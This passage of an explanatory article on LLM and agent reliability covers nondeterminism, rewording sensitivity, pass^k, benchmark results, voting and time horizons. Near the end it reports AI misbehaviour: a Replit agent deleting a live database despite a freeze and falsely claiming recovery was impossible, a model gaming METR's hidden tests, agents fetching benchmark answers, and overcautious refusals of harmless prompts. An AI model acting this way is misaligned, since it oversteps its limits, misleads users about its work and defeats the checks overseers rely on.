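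Both of Feynman's birthplaces are correct, but this kind of variation can also make an answer wrong. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With the 16-bit number format BF16, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of up to 9%. With 32-bit numbers, it barely varied. Reasoning models often have near-ties between their top two tokens. They also write out long working before they answer, so a swap between those tokens can affect more of the text that follows.

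#### What repeatable answers cost

Engineers can remove the effect by keeping the order of the additions the same for every batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of a similar deterministic mode in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. In 50 trials of each test, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one in every test.

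Deterministic modes are slower. A job that took Thinking Machines Lab's server 26 seconds in normal mode took 42 seconds in the improved deterministic mode. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a worse slowdown on a shared server. The server generated 931 tokens per second while handling 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why companies mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification.

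Zhao and colleagues found a faster method. Their system processes each customer's prompt separately, then pads the batch with dummy entries during generation, so that the batch always has the same size and the software divides the sums in the same way. One step of generation took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 19.4 for the ordinary method and 88.4 for the fixed order of additions. Sampling is also repeatable if the operator fixes the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. The method guarantees repeatable answers only while the model, hardware, software and number of GPUs stay the same.

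An operator could use a deterministic server to reproduce the exact answer a customer complained about, which is otherwise hard to do. But if the model misreads the tariff, the server will repeat the mistake every time it gets the same request. Customers who phrase the same question differently may also still get different answers.

### Reworded questions

"Will I have to pay if I change my plan?" and "Is there a charge for switching to another tariff?" mean the same thing, but the model receives them as different sequences of tokens, which lead to different scores. Nothing in the calculation guarantees that inputs with the same meaning will produce answers with the same meaning.

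In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often models answer a question differently when it is reworded. They tested 13 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and several open models, on factual and mathematical questions, using greedy decoding. GPT-4.1-mini, one of the tested models, wrote the rewordings. The researchers discarded those that shared at least 80% of their words with the original, then had GPT-4.1-mini and a second, more specialised model check that the meaning hadn't changed. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, in per cent.

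| Test | Right, original wording | Right, average over all wordings | Right, majority vote over all wordings | Questions with conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 38.3 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 29.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 21.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0 | 89.7 | 93.6 | 15.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 7.7 |

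On SimpleQA, rewording changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point because gains and losses canceled out, but almost 30% of the questions got conflicting results. In the most extreme case, a small Qwen model on TruthfulQA, the majority vote over all wordings was exactly as accurate as the original wording, but the two had different results on 23% of the questions.

On the factual tests a result could be right, wrong or not attempted, so some conflicts are between a false answer and an abstention rather than a right answer and a wrong one. Some rewordings may also have changed the meaning slightly, though people who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the test, asked exactly the same thing. The conclusions held under stricter checks. Load may have caused a few of the conflicts, because OpenAI's models run on shared servers.

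Layout, like wording, can change a model's answer. Faghih and colleagues cite research by Sclar and others in which trivial formatting changes moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. An operator who tidies the assistant's instructions should therefore rerun the tests, even if the meaning hasn't changed.

In the Qwen 3 family, larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent. All 13 models are old, and current ones would probably do better on these questions.

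Faghih and colleagues also tried having the model rewrite the question in several ways before answering it. They count this remedy as an improvement because six of seven models gave more right answers on SimpleQA, but the gain looks much less attractive once wrong answers are included. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it abstained far less often. Only GPT-4.1 gave more right answers (39.4% to 41.8%) with hardly any increase in wrong ones (50.0% to 50.2%).

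### Counting successes over several attempts

When answers vary, a single accuracy figure leaves out something an operator needs to know. Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

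If a model has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 99.99%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is about 66%. More attempts raise the first figure and lower the second.

In practice nobody knows p. Researchers run a prompt n times, count the c correct answers, and calculate what would happen if they drew k of those runs at random without putting any back:

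pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and is zero if k is larger than n. Suppose the billing assistant answers a question correctly in five of six runs. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and five of those exclude the failed run. Pass^4 is therefore 5/15, or 33%. Pass@4 is 100%, because any four runs include a success. With only one correct run out of six, pass@4 would still be 67% and pass^4 would be zero.

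Pass@k suits a programmer who can run automatic tests on several attempts and keep one that works. A customer gets one answer and can't test it, and the company needs the assistant to be right for every customer, so pass^k is closer to what the company cares about.

### Humanity's First Exam

The most thorough recent test of this kind is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Google gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people can solve quickly. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

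The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variants. The variants change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture but require the same skill. The correct answer may differ between variants, so the test is somewhat broader than one that only rewords prompts. The prompts include an image in 79 families and are text only in the other 57.

Four people attempted each seed prompt using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three people succeeded, then removed many more families in a quality audit. On the remaining seeds, people answered correctly 90.8% of the time.

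Each model answered every prompt six times, without tools. The strictest measure, family pass^4, is the probability that all 16 attempts succeed when a model tries each of a family's four prompts four times. The table shows results, in per cent, for eight of the models at their highest tested effort setting.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of 4 on a prompt | All 4 on a prompt | All 16 in a family |
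|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

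The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one attempt, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 attempts had to succeed. Small differences in accuracy also grew. Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one attempt and by 29.4 points across a whole family of prompts. Yet the top 12 models almost always solved at least one prompt in a family, so they rarely lacked the skill altogether.

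#### Failures on particular prompts

A model that is right 96.8% of the time would pass all 16 of 16 independent attempts only about 59% of the time (0.968¹⁶). Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8% because its failures cluster on particular prompts. In the extreme case, it would fail some prompts every time and never fail the others. Its 3.2% error rate would then come from about 17 of the 544 prompts. If those 17 were all in different families, Neon would pass 119 of the 136 families, or 87.5%, which is close to its actual score.

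The failures cluster much less by family. Neon passed all four attempts on a single prompt 95.6% of the time. If results on the four prompts in a family were independent, it would pass every attempt in 83.5% of families (0.956⁴), about two points below the actual figure. Failing one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model will fail near-copies of that prompt. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one prompt.

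Like the patterned assistant, these models tend to repeat a failure, so asking again often doesn't help. But as with the erratic assistant, nobody has a simple rule for predicting which prompts will fail. A company that tested only one version of each common question could easily miss the version that fails.

Switching to another supplier may not help either, because different models often fail the same prompt. In one family of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three prompts had only 11 failed runs in total.

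#### Images, effort and human difficulty

An AI judge attributed about 73% of the wrong answers to errors in reading images, and a second judge attributed 72%. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Many answers were off by one. The top nine models passed 83% to 97% of the text-only families, but 64% to 89% of those with images.

Some other errors came from falling back on familiar patterns. In about 8% of the wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given. Smaller models sometimes worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

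Models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer, and more effort helps mostly on text tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 97.5% of the mathematical and rule-following families at high effort, compared with 55.1% at low effort. On vision families, its pass rate rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Neon did about as well at low effort as at its highest setting, using less than a tenth as many reasoning tokens. But GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 92.4% to 74.3% at low effort. An operator who lowers the setting to save money might lose little performance or a lot, depending on the model.

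The tasks that are hard for people also differ from those that are hard for models. Across all the candidate seeds, people were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%). In the final test, models were right 98% of the time on the mathematical seeds and 83% of the time on vision. The two sets of prompts differ, so only the order is comparable, and it is clearly reversed. Prompts that all four people solved were no easier for models than prompts that one person got wrong. An assistant that handles the arithmetic on a bill well may therefore still misread a simple photograph of one.

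#### Limits of the test

Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that had made models fail. Each seed prompt had to make at least one of five models fail at least once, and each variant at least one of seven, so the scores can't serve as failure rates in ordinary use. Most of the ranked models came out after the researchers had finished writing the prompts, so those models' failures didn't determine the selection.

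Refusals count as failures, which affected only Anthropic's models and lowered Opus 5.5's family pass^4 by about 4.4 points. This seems fair for prompts as harmless as counting mugs, but it means the score mixes refusals by an overcautious filter with errors in visual perception.

Google's researchers also ranked Google's own models, used a Gemini model to grade the answers, and generated most of the images with Gemini. The results show no obvious favouritism, since OpenAI's models took the top two places. An audit by Claude Fable 5.2 found that only about 3% of the answers marked wrong might have been defensible. Many of the gaps between neighbouring models are too small to matter. Neon's score of 85.8%, for example, has a margin of error of 5.8 points.

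The human comparison is weaker than the benchmark's name suggests. People attempted only the seeds, and only once each, so nobody knows how often a person would get all 16 attempts right. They scored 90.8% on one attempt, which is lower than the best models' scores. But people who miscount the mugs will often correct themselves on a second look, which models often fail to do.

### Majority voting

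Asking several times and taking the most common answer would help the erratic assistant but not the patterned one. With a real model, the benefit depends on how often it gets that particular question right. The table shows the chance that a majority of five attempts is right, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Chance that a majority of five is right |
|---|---|
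| 80% | 94% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 0% | 0% |

Voting corrects occasional errors but makes accuracy worse on questions that the model usually gets wrong in the same way. If the wrong answers differ, the right answer can win with less than half the votes.

Kelly and colleagues didn't test voting, but their results indicate how much it could help. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and no number of votes is likely to fix those. The rest came from prompts that a model sometimes got right, and voting would fix some of them.

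Voting would gain next to nothing for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It succeeded at least once in four attempts on 97.9% of prompts and all four times on 97.5%. The difference is less than half a percentage point, so it consistently fails almost every prompt it fails at all. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the difference is 31 points, so voting could correct many of its failures. Voting may therefore be most useful for improving a cheap model, although five attempts cost about five times as much as one.

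Faghih and colleagues tested a majority vote across different wordings of each question. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on school mathematics from an average of 89.7% to 93.6%. That is only about as accurate as the model was with the original wording, but the gain is real because customers don't all use that wording. On SimpleQA, where GPT-4o is usually wrong or abstains, voting lowered its accuracy from 17.4% to 16.3%.

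Voting also requires answers that software can compare. Votes for a fee of £10 are easy to count, but five explanations of a bill are harder to compare, because they might contain the same error in different words, or agree on the cause and disagree on the amount. Agents' runs are also hard to compare, because two runs can take different actions and reach the same result.

### When a consistent model repeats its mistakes

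Instead of voting, some operators have the model check its own draft and pass the answer on if it finds no fault. This works only if the model applies the same standard when it checks as when it writes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured whether ten models did so. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the rewritten question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.40 on this test. They averaged 0.89 when they had to give a valid example of a concept and later recognise it as valid.

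Consistency here means agreement between writing and checking, not identical answers to repeated requests. It still seems obviously good in a model that reviews its own drafts.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these scores with how often each model reproduced medical mistakes from a collection confirmed by doctors. The more self-consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for each model's performance on ordinary medical exam questions. In their statistical model, moving from chance-level to perfect consistency roughly triples the odds of reproducing a mistake.

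One plausible reason is that a model can consistently apply an incomplete rule. When someone describes worrying symptoms, the model may give sensible general advice but omit the signs that mean they should go to hospital. If its rule for a complete answer doesn't include those signs, it will approve its own draft. The association weakened considerably when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out the one test of whether a model endorses a right answer with incomplete reasoning.

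The evidence for the dilemma is thin, though. The association appears between models but not within them, so a model's consistency on a particular medical concept doesn't predict its mistakes on that concept. The analysis has 440 data points, but they come from only ten models, and some other difference between the models could explain the association. For example, some models may be more inclined to say yes, which would make them look consistent whenever the right response was to approve their own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency.

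Even if the association is spurious, a model's approval of its own draft is poor evidence that the draft is right. The billing company would do better to use ordinary software to compare every quoted fee with the price list. A second model from another supplier would be a weaker check, because the 18 models often failed the same prompts.

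## Failures that build up over long tasks

Checking every quoted fee against the price list works as long as the billing assistant only answers questions. Suppose the company turns it into an agent that can correct bills. To refund a wrong charge, the agent has to find the customer's contract, identify the charge, look up the policy that applied on that date, calculate the refund, issue it and record the reason. A mistake in any of these six steps can make the result wrong.

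As with repeated attempts, if each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n steps succeed is

task success = pⁿ

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the agent handles the refund correctly about 94% of the time, but a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time. That figure rises to 90% if the per-step rate is 99.9% and falls below 1% if it is 95%. An agent that must complete 90% of its 100-step tasks can therefore make only about one mistake per thousand steps.

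### Recovery, harmless mistakes and shared causes

Real agents often do better than this, mainly because they can recover from mistakes. A coding agent runs its program, gets an error message and fixes the line that caused it. If an agent repairs nine in ten of its own mistakes, a 1% failure rate per step becomes 0.1%, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Recovery is easier in some work than in other work, since an agent can easily correct a typo in a draft but may never get back money it sent to the wrong customer.

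Many steps also don't affect the outcome, such as opening an unneeded file or searching twice for the same thing. If only 20 of the 100 steps can ruin the task, the agent succeeds 82% of the time.

The formula also assumes every task is equally hard. Suppose an agent never fails a step in half of its tasks and succeeds at 98% of steps in the other half. Its average success rate is still 99% per step, but it completes about 57% of its 100-step tasks, not the 37% the formula gives. All its failures are in the harder half, much like the patterned assistant's.

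Within a single task, though, one mistake can cause others, as when models in the HalluHard conversations repeated their own incorrect references. An agent that opens the wrong contract can carry out the next five steps correctly and still refund the wrong person. These effects work in opposite directions, so researchers have to measure how success changes with task length.

### Time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of the task. An agent then attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the scores:

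probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR takes the 80% horizon from the same curve.

A time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The people METR hires start with little knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours and might take an experienced colleague much less. Solving 1,000 one-hour problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because the problems don't depend on each other.

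In March 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, which METR needed because its older set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

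The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. In a March note, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models ran out of tasks they couldn't do. Fixing one statistical mistake had lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

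### From 50% to 99%

Few companies would let an agent issue refunds if it failed half the time, so the horizons at higher success rates matter more to them. The philosopher Toby Ord examined a simple way to estimate these in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, published in 2025. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, its success rate halves with every additional h:

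probability of success = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the step formula again, with minutes in place of steps. For a 50% horizon of 27 hours, it gives the following results.

| Success rate required | Longest task, as a share of the 50% horizon | Longest task if the 50% horizon is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 32% | about 9 hours |
| 90% | 15% | about 4 hours |
| 99% | 1.4% | 23 minutes |
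| 99.9% | 0.14% | 2 minutes |

METR's measurements are less favourable than a constant failure rate would predict. OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, which would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes if the failure rate were constant. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes that METR's results put it at 25 minutes. If the newest models' curves have the same shape as GPT-5's, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about five hours, not the nine that a constant failure rate would imply. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about six minutes.

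That last figure is an extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks. A few broken tasks could also distort the result, because at that level a model can fail only one task in a hundred.

GPT-5's results on individual tasks help explain why the constant rate is too optimistic. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on all six attempts for about a third of the tasks, failed all six for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would have passed all six on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Something other than length makes particular tasks hard for a model, and it can be present in short tasks too.

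Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found more evidence of this when re-estimating the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks got hardly any more difficult for AI, whereas a constant failure rate would give a 30-minute task roughly 15 times the risk of a 2-minute one. The 23 minutes in the table therefore fall in a range where length poorly predicts failure. An operator who cuts a long job into short pieces to make an agent more reliable may gain much less than the formula predicts.

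### Horizons in real work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, unlike most real jobs. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how well agents do the work that the company's own researchers give them. The agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This suggests a 50% horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that agents finish half the time) of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's best figure.

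The gap looks even larger at 80% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's chart, which gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

However, the extrapolation is too high. The best public model METR tested reached 27 hours at 50% success in November, and its 80% horizon must be shorter. At five to nine hours, that horizon would be about 25 to 45 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, close to the factor of 33 that Naam finds when comparing the same models on both measures. Some of the remaining gap may come from delegated tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks.

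In OpenAI's figures, agents finish 46% of tasks lasting about three hours. If their failure rate were constant over time, they would finish 80% of tasks lasting around 50 minutes. They reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes, so they must fail many short tasks as well. A short request can be as ambiguous as a long one, because a researcher who asks for a quick change to a familiar project may leave most of the context unsaid.

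Hong (2026) reached a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Measuring how agents fail

A time horizon counts only successes. Rabanser and colleagues studied how agents behave when a task is repeated, when something breaks, and when they fail. They tested 15 models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need several steps of research, often with files or the web, and on τ-bench, where the agent deals with simulated customers. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers then repeated the tasks with tools that timed out or returned errors, with data in a different order or format, and with reworded instructions.

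From the results they calculated twelve metrics in four dimensions. The first is consistency, and its most important part is whether repeated attempts have the same outcome:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

For each task, p̂ is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the outcome was the same every time. The full consistency score also includes how similar the agent's actions were across attempts and how much the time and cost varied. An auditor reconstructing why a customer got a refund would care about the actions, and whoever pays for the model would care about the cost.

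An earlier version of the paper gave a score of zero to every task whose attempts didn't all agree, because of an error in its variance calculation. Four readers noticed the error, and the version published at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, uses the formula above.

The other three dimensions work as follows:

- Robustness is accuracy under a disturbance divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The score averages this ratio over the three kinds of disturbance.
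- Predictability is 1 minus the average of (c − y)². Here c is the agent's stated confidence, and y is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed.
- Safety is 1 minus the probability that the agent breaks a rule, multiplied by the average severity of the violations. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. A safety score can be high even if violations are fairly common. For example, an agent that breaks a rule in 6% of its tasks, with an average severity of about 0.5, scores 0.97.

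#### Results for 15 models

The table shows six of the 15 agents on the leaderboard of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the researchers maintain.

| Rank by reliability | Accuracy | Reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 6 (GPT-5.5) | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
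| 10 | 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 13 | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 15 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

More accurate agents are generally more reliable, but the agent ranked tenth for reliability is about half as accurate as the one ranked thirteenth. The most accurate agent ranks third because it is less consistent than the top two.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the structured customer service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA's more open-ended questions. Recent models' confidence estimates were more accurate, and the models broke fewer rules. But the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which is a problem for a company that wants an agent to correct bills.

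Consistency remained weak. The highest outcome consistency on the leaderboard is 0.87, about what an agent would score if, on one task in five, one of its five attempts ended differently from the other four. Agents chose similar kinds of action each time but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve the same problem in more ways.

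Most agents coped well when a tool failed or a data format changed, but reworded instructions caused more trouble. Even the top-ranked agent lost 16% of its accuracy when its instructions were rephrased, and the worst lost 24%. A customer is much more likely to phrase a request unusually than to encounter a broken database, so an operator should probably test how agents handle different wording first.

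The overall score makes progress look somewhat slower than it is. Robustness, which makes up a third of the score, was already between 0.84 and 0.99 and had little room to rise. Agents can also score well on outcome consistency by failing every time. The last-place agent completes only one task in six, yet its outcome consistency is 0.80, higher than GPT-5.5's 0.71. A company comparing two agents would learn more from the separate scores, read alongside accuracy, than from the average.

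### Whether better models solve the problem

An agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent and robust, and can safely be confident. One could therefore object that reliability needs no separate attention as long as developers keep improving capability.

There is some evidence for this. On the short puzzles of Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra had almost no inconsistency left. METR's 50% and 80% horizons have also grown at similar rates, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If the failure rate stays constant throughout a task, moving from 50% to 99% success on a 27-hour task would take about six doublings of the horizon, or 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If success falls with task length the way it does for GPT-5, it would take 29 months. Both estimates assume that a trend measured on checkable tasks continues for that long.

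Rabanser and colleagues reply that capability gains don't automatically bring reliability, and that developers have to work on it directly. They point out that calibration and safety, which developers have deliberately tried to improve, got noticeably better, while consistency didn't. Newer results on the Princeton tracker support their argument. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability rose much more slowly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

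A model's reliability also depends on the task. In Princeton's profile, GPT-5.5 has a consistency of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other. All four models predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, so the pattern may have changed since.

The objection is strongest for a task that stays the same. If the billing company only wants refunds processed, it can wait for a model that gets practically all of them right. But people tend to give better models longer and harder jobs. OpenAI's researchers now delegate tasks that take hours, and the agents fail about half of those that take two to four hours. As long as this continues, agents will spend much of their time on tasks they sometimes fail, so how they fail will matter.

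### A deleted database

The deleted Replit database on Rabanser and colleagues' list belonged to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an application with Replit's coding agent in July 2025. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent said this was impossible, but he recovered it with an ordinary rollback. Business Insider and Tom's Hardware covered the incident at the time.

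The second error could have been worse than the first, because if Lemkin had believed the agent, a temporary loss might have become permanent. An agent's account of its mistake comes from the same model that made the mistake, so a user needs another way to find out what happened, such as a log or a backup.

The freeze also existed only as an instruction in the agent's input. The agent still had the technical permission to delete the database, and nothing outside the model blocked it from doing so. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. That separation works however the model interprets its instructions. The billing company could similarly set the payment software to reject any refund larger than the original charge.

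Attackers can also make agents fail. An agent reads emails, web pages and documents from outsiders, and it may treat hostile text in them as instructions. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their tests, so a high robustness score is no evidence that an agent can resist them.

### What an automatic check can remove

A check placed between the agent and the outside world can catch errors of either origin. If a share e of the agent's results are wrong, and the check catches a share d of the wrong ones, the errors left over are

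remaining errors = e × (1 − d)

If 8% of a coding agent's changes to a program are faulty and automatic tests catch three-quarters of those, 2% of all changes are faulty and get through. The same arithmetic applies to a human reviewer.

Checks also help with long tasks because they let an agent correct a mistake before building on it. If a check catches nine in ten failed steps and the agent successfully repairs them, the effect is the same as that of the recovery described earlier.

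The formula counts the remaining errors as a share of everything the agent produced. A user sees only the results that passed, and among those the share of errors is

e × (1 − d) / (1 − e × d)

if the check never rejects good work. For an accurate agent the difference is small. But if half the results are wrong and the check catches 90% of them, the remaining errors are 5% of all results and about 9% of those the user sees. A good check therefore can't fully make up for a bad agent.

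A second check helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. If two checks each catch 90% of errors and miss errors independently, 1% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, as two language models may, the second check adds nothing.

#### Retries and loopholes

Operators often let an agent retry a task until its work passes a check. This is fine if the agent can do the task and just made a mistake. If it can't, each retry gives a wrong result another chance to pass. If the check catches 90% of wrong results, independently each time, an agent that never finds the right answer still has an 88% chance of passing within 20 attempts, and the operator would see that as a success.

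An agent may also find loopholes in the check. METR (2026) observed this when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup, and the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. OpenAI had to approve the text before METR published it, which makes the unflattering finding more credible.

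Rabanser and colleagues found similar problems in their own tests. Some agents went directly to websites that had copies of the GAIA answers. The software running the benchmark also stored the correct answer in a folder that the agents could open. The researchers blocked access to both and removed the benchmark's name from file paths.

A catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes may overstate how many mistakes a check will catch when an agent is under pressure to pass it. A coding team can reduce the problem by keeping some tests where the agent can't access them and having someone read a sample of the changes that passed.

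### Work without a decisive check

Some checks take little time or money and are nearly conclusive. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. If it accepts the proof, the theorem holds as written, and a person only has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Software tests are weaker, because they cover only the cases that someone thought of, but they run in seconds.

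Checks of this kind filter a finished model's output, and developers can also use them in reinforcement learning to reward correct answers millions of times. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily verify an answer. It cautions that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks without such verification.

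Work that needs judgement has no comparable check. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their claim is about where the improvement happens. Kapoor and Narayanan also co-wrote the agent reliability paper.

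METR's results show a large gap but don't clearly show that it is growing. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That is progress, but its pace is hard to compare with a doubling every 3.6 months because the two scales have no common unit. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

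Failures are also harder to notice without a decisive check. When a test fails, the agent and its operator find out at once, but a poor research plan may look reasonable for months, and by then other work may depend on it. In the formula for remaining errors, d is low, and nobody knows how low because measuring it requires someone who can tell which results were wrong.

Many jobs contain both kinds of work. Ordinary software can confirm that a refund matches the price list, that it goes to the account that paid, and that the customer hasn't already received it. It can't easily check whether the customer deserved a refund if that depends on what a salesperson promised over the phone. The company could let the agent issue the refunds that these checks cover and send the disputed ones to staff. For cases in between, the agent would need to detect when it is likely to be wrong.

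## Knowing in advance when the model will be wrong

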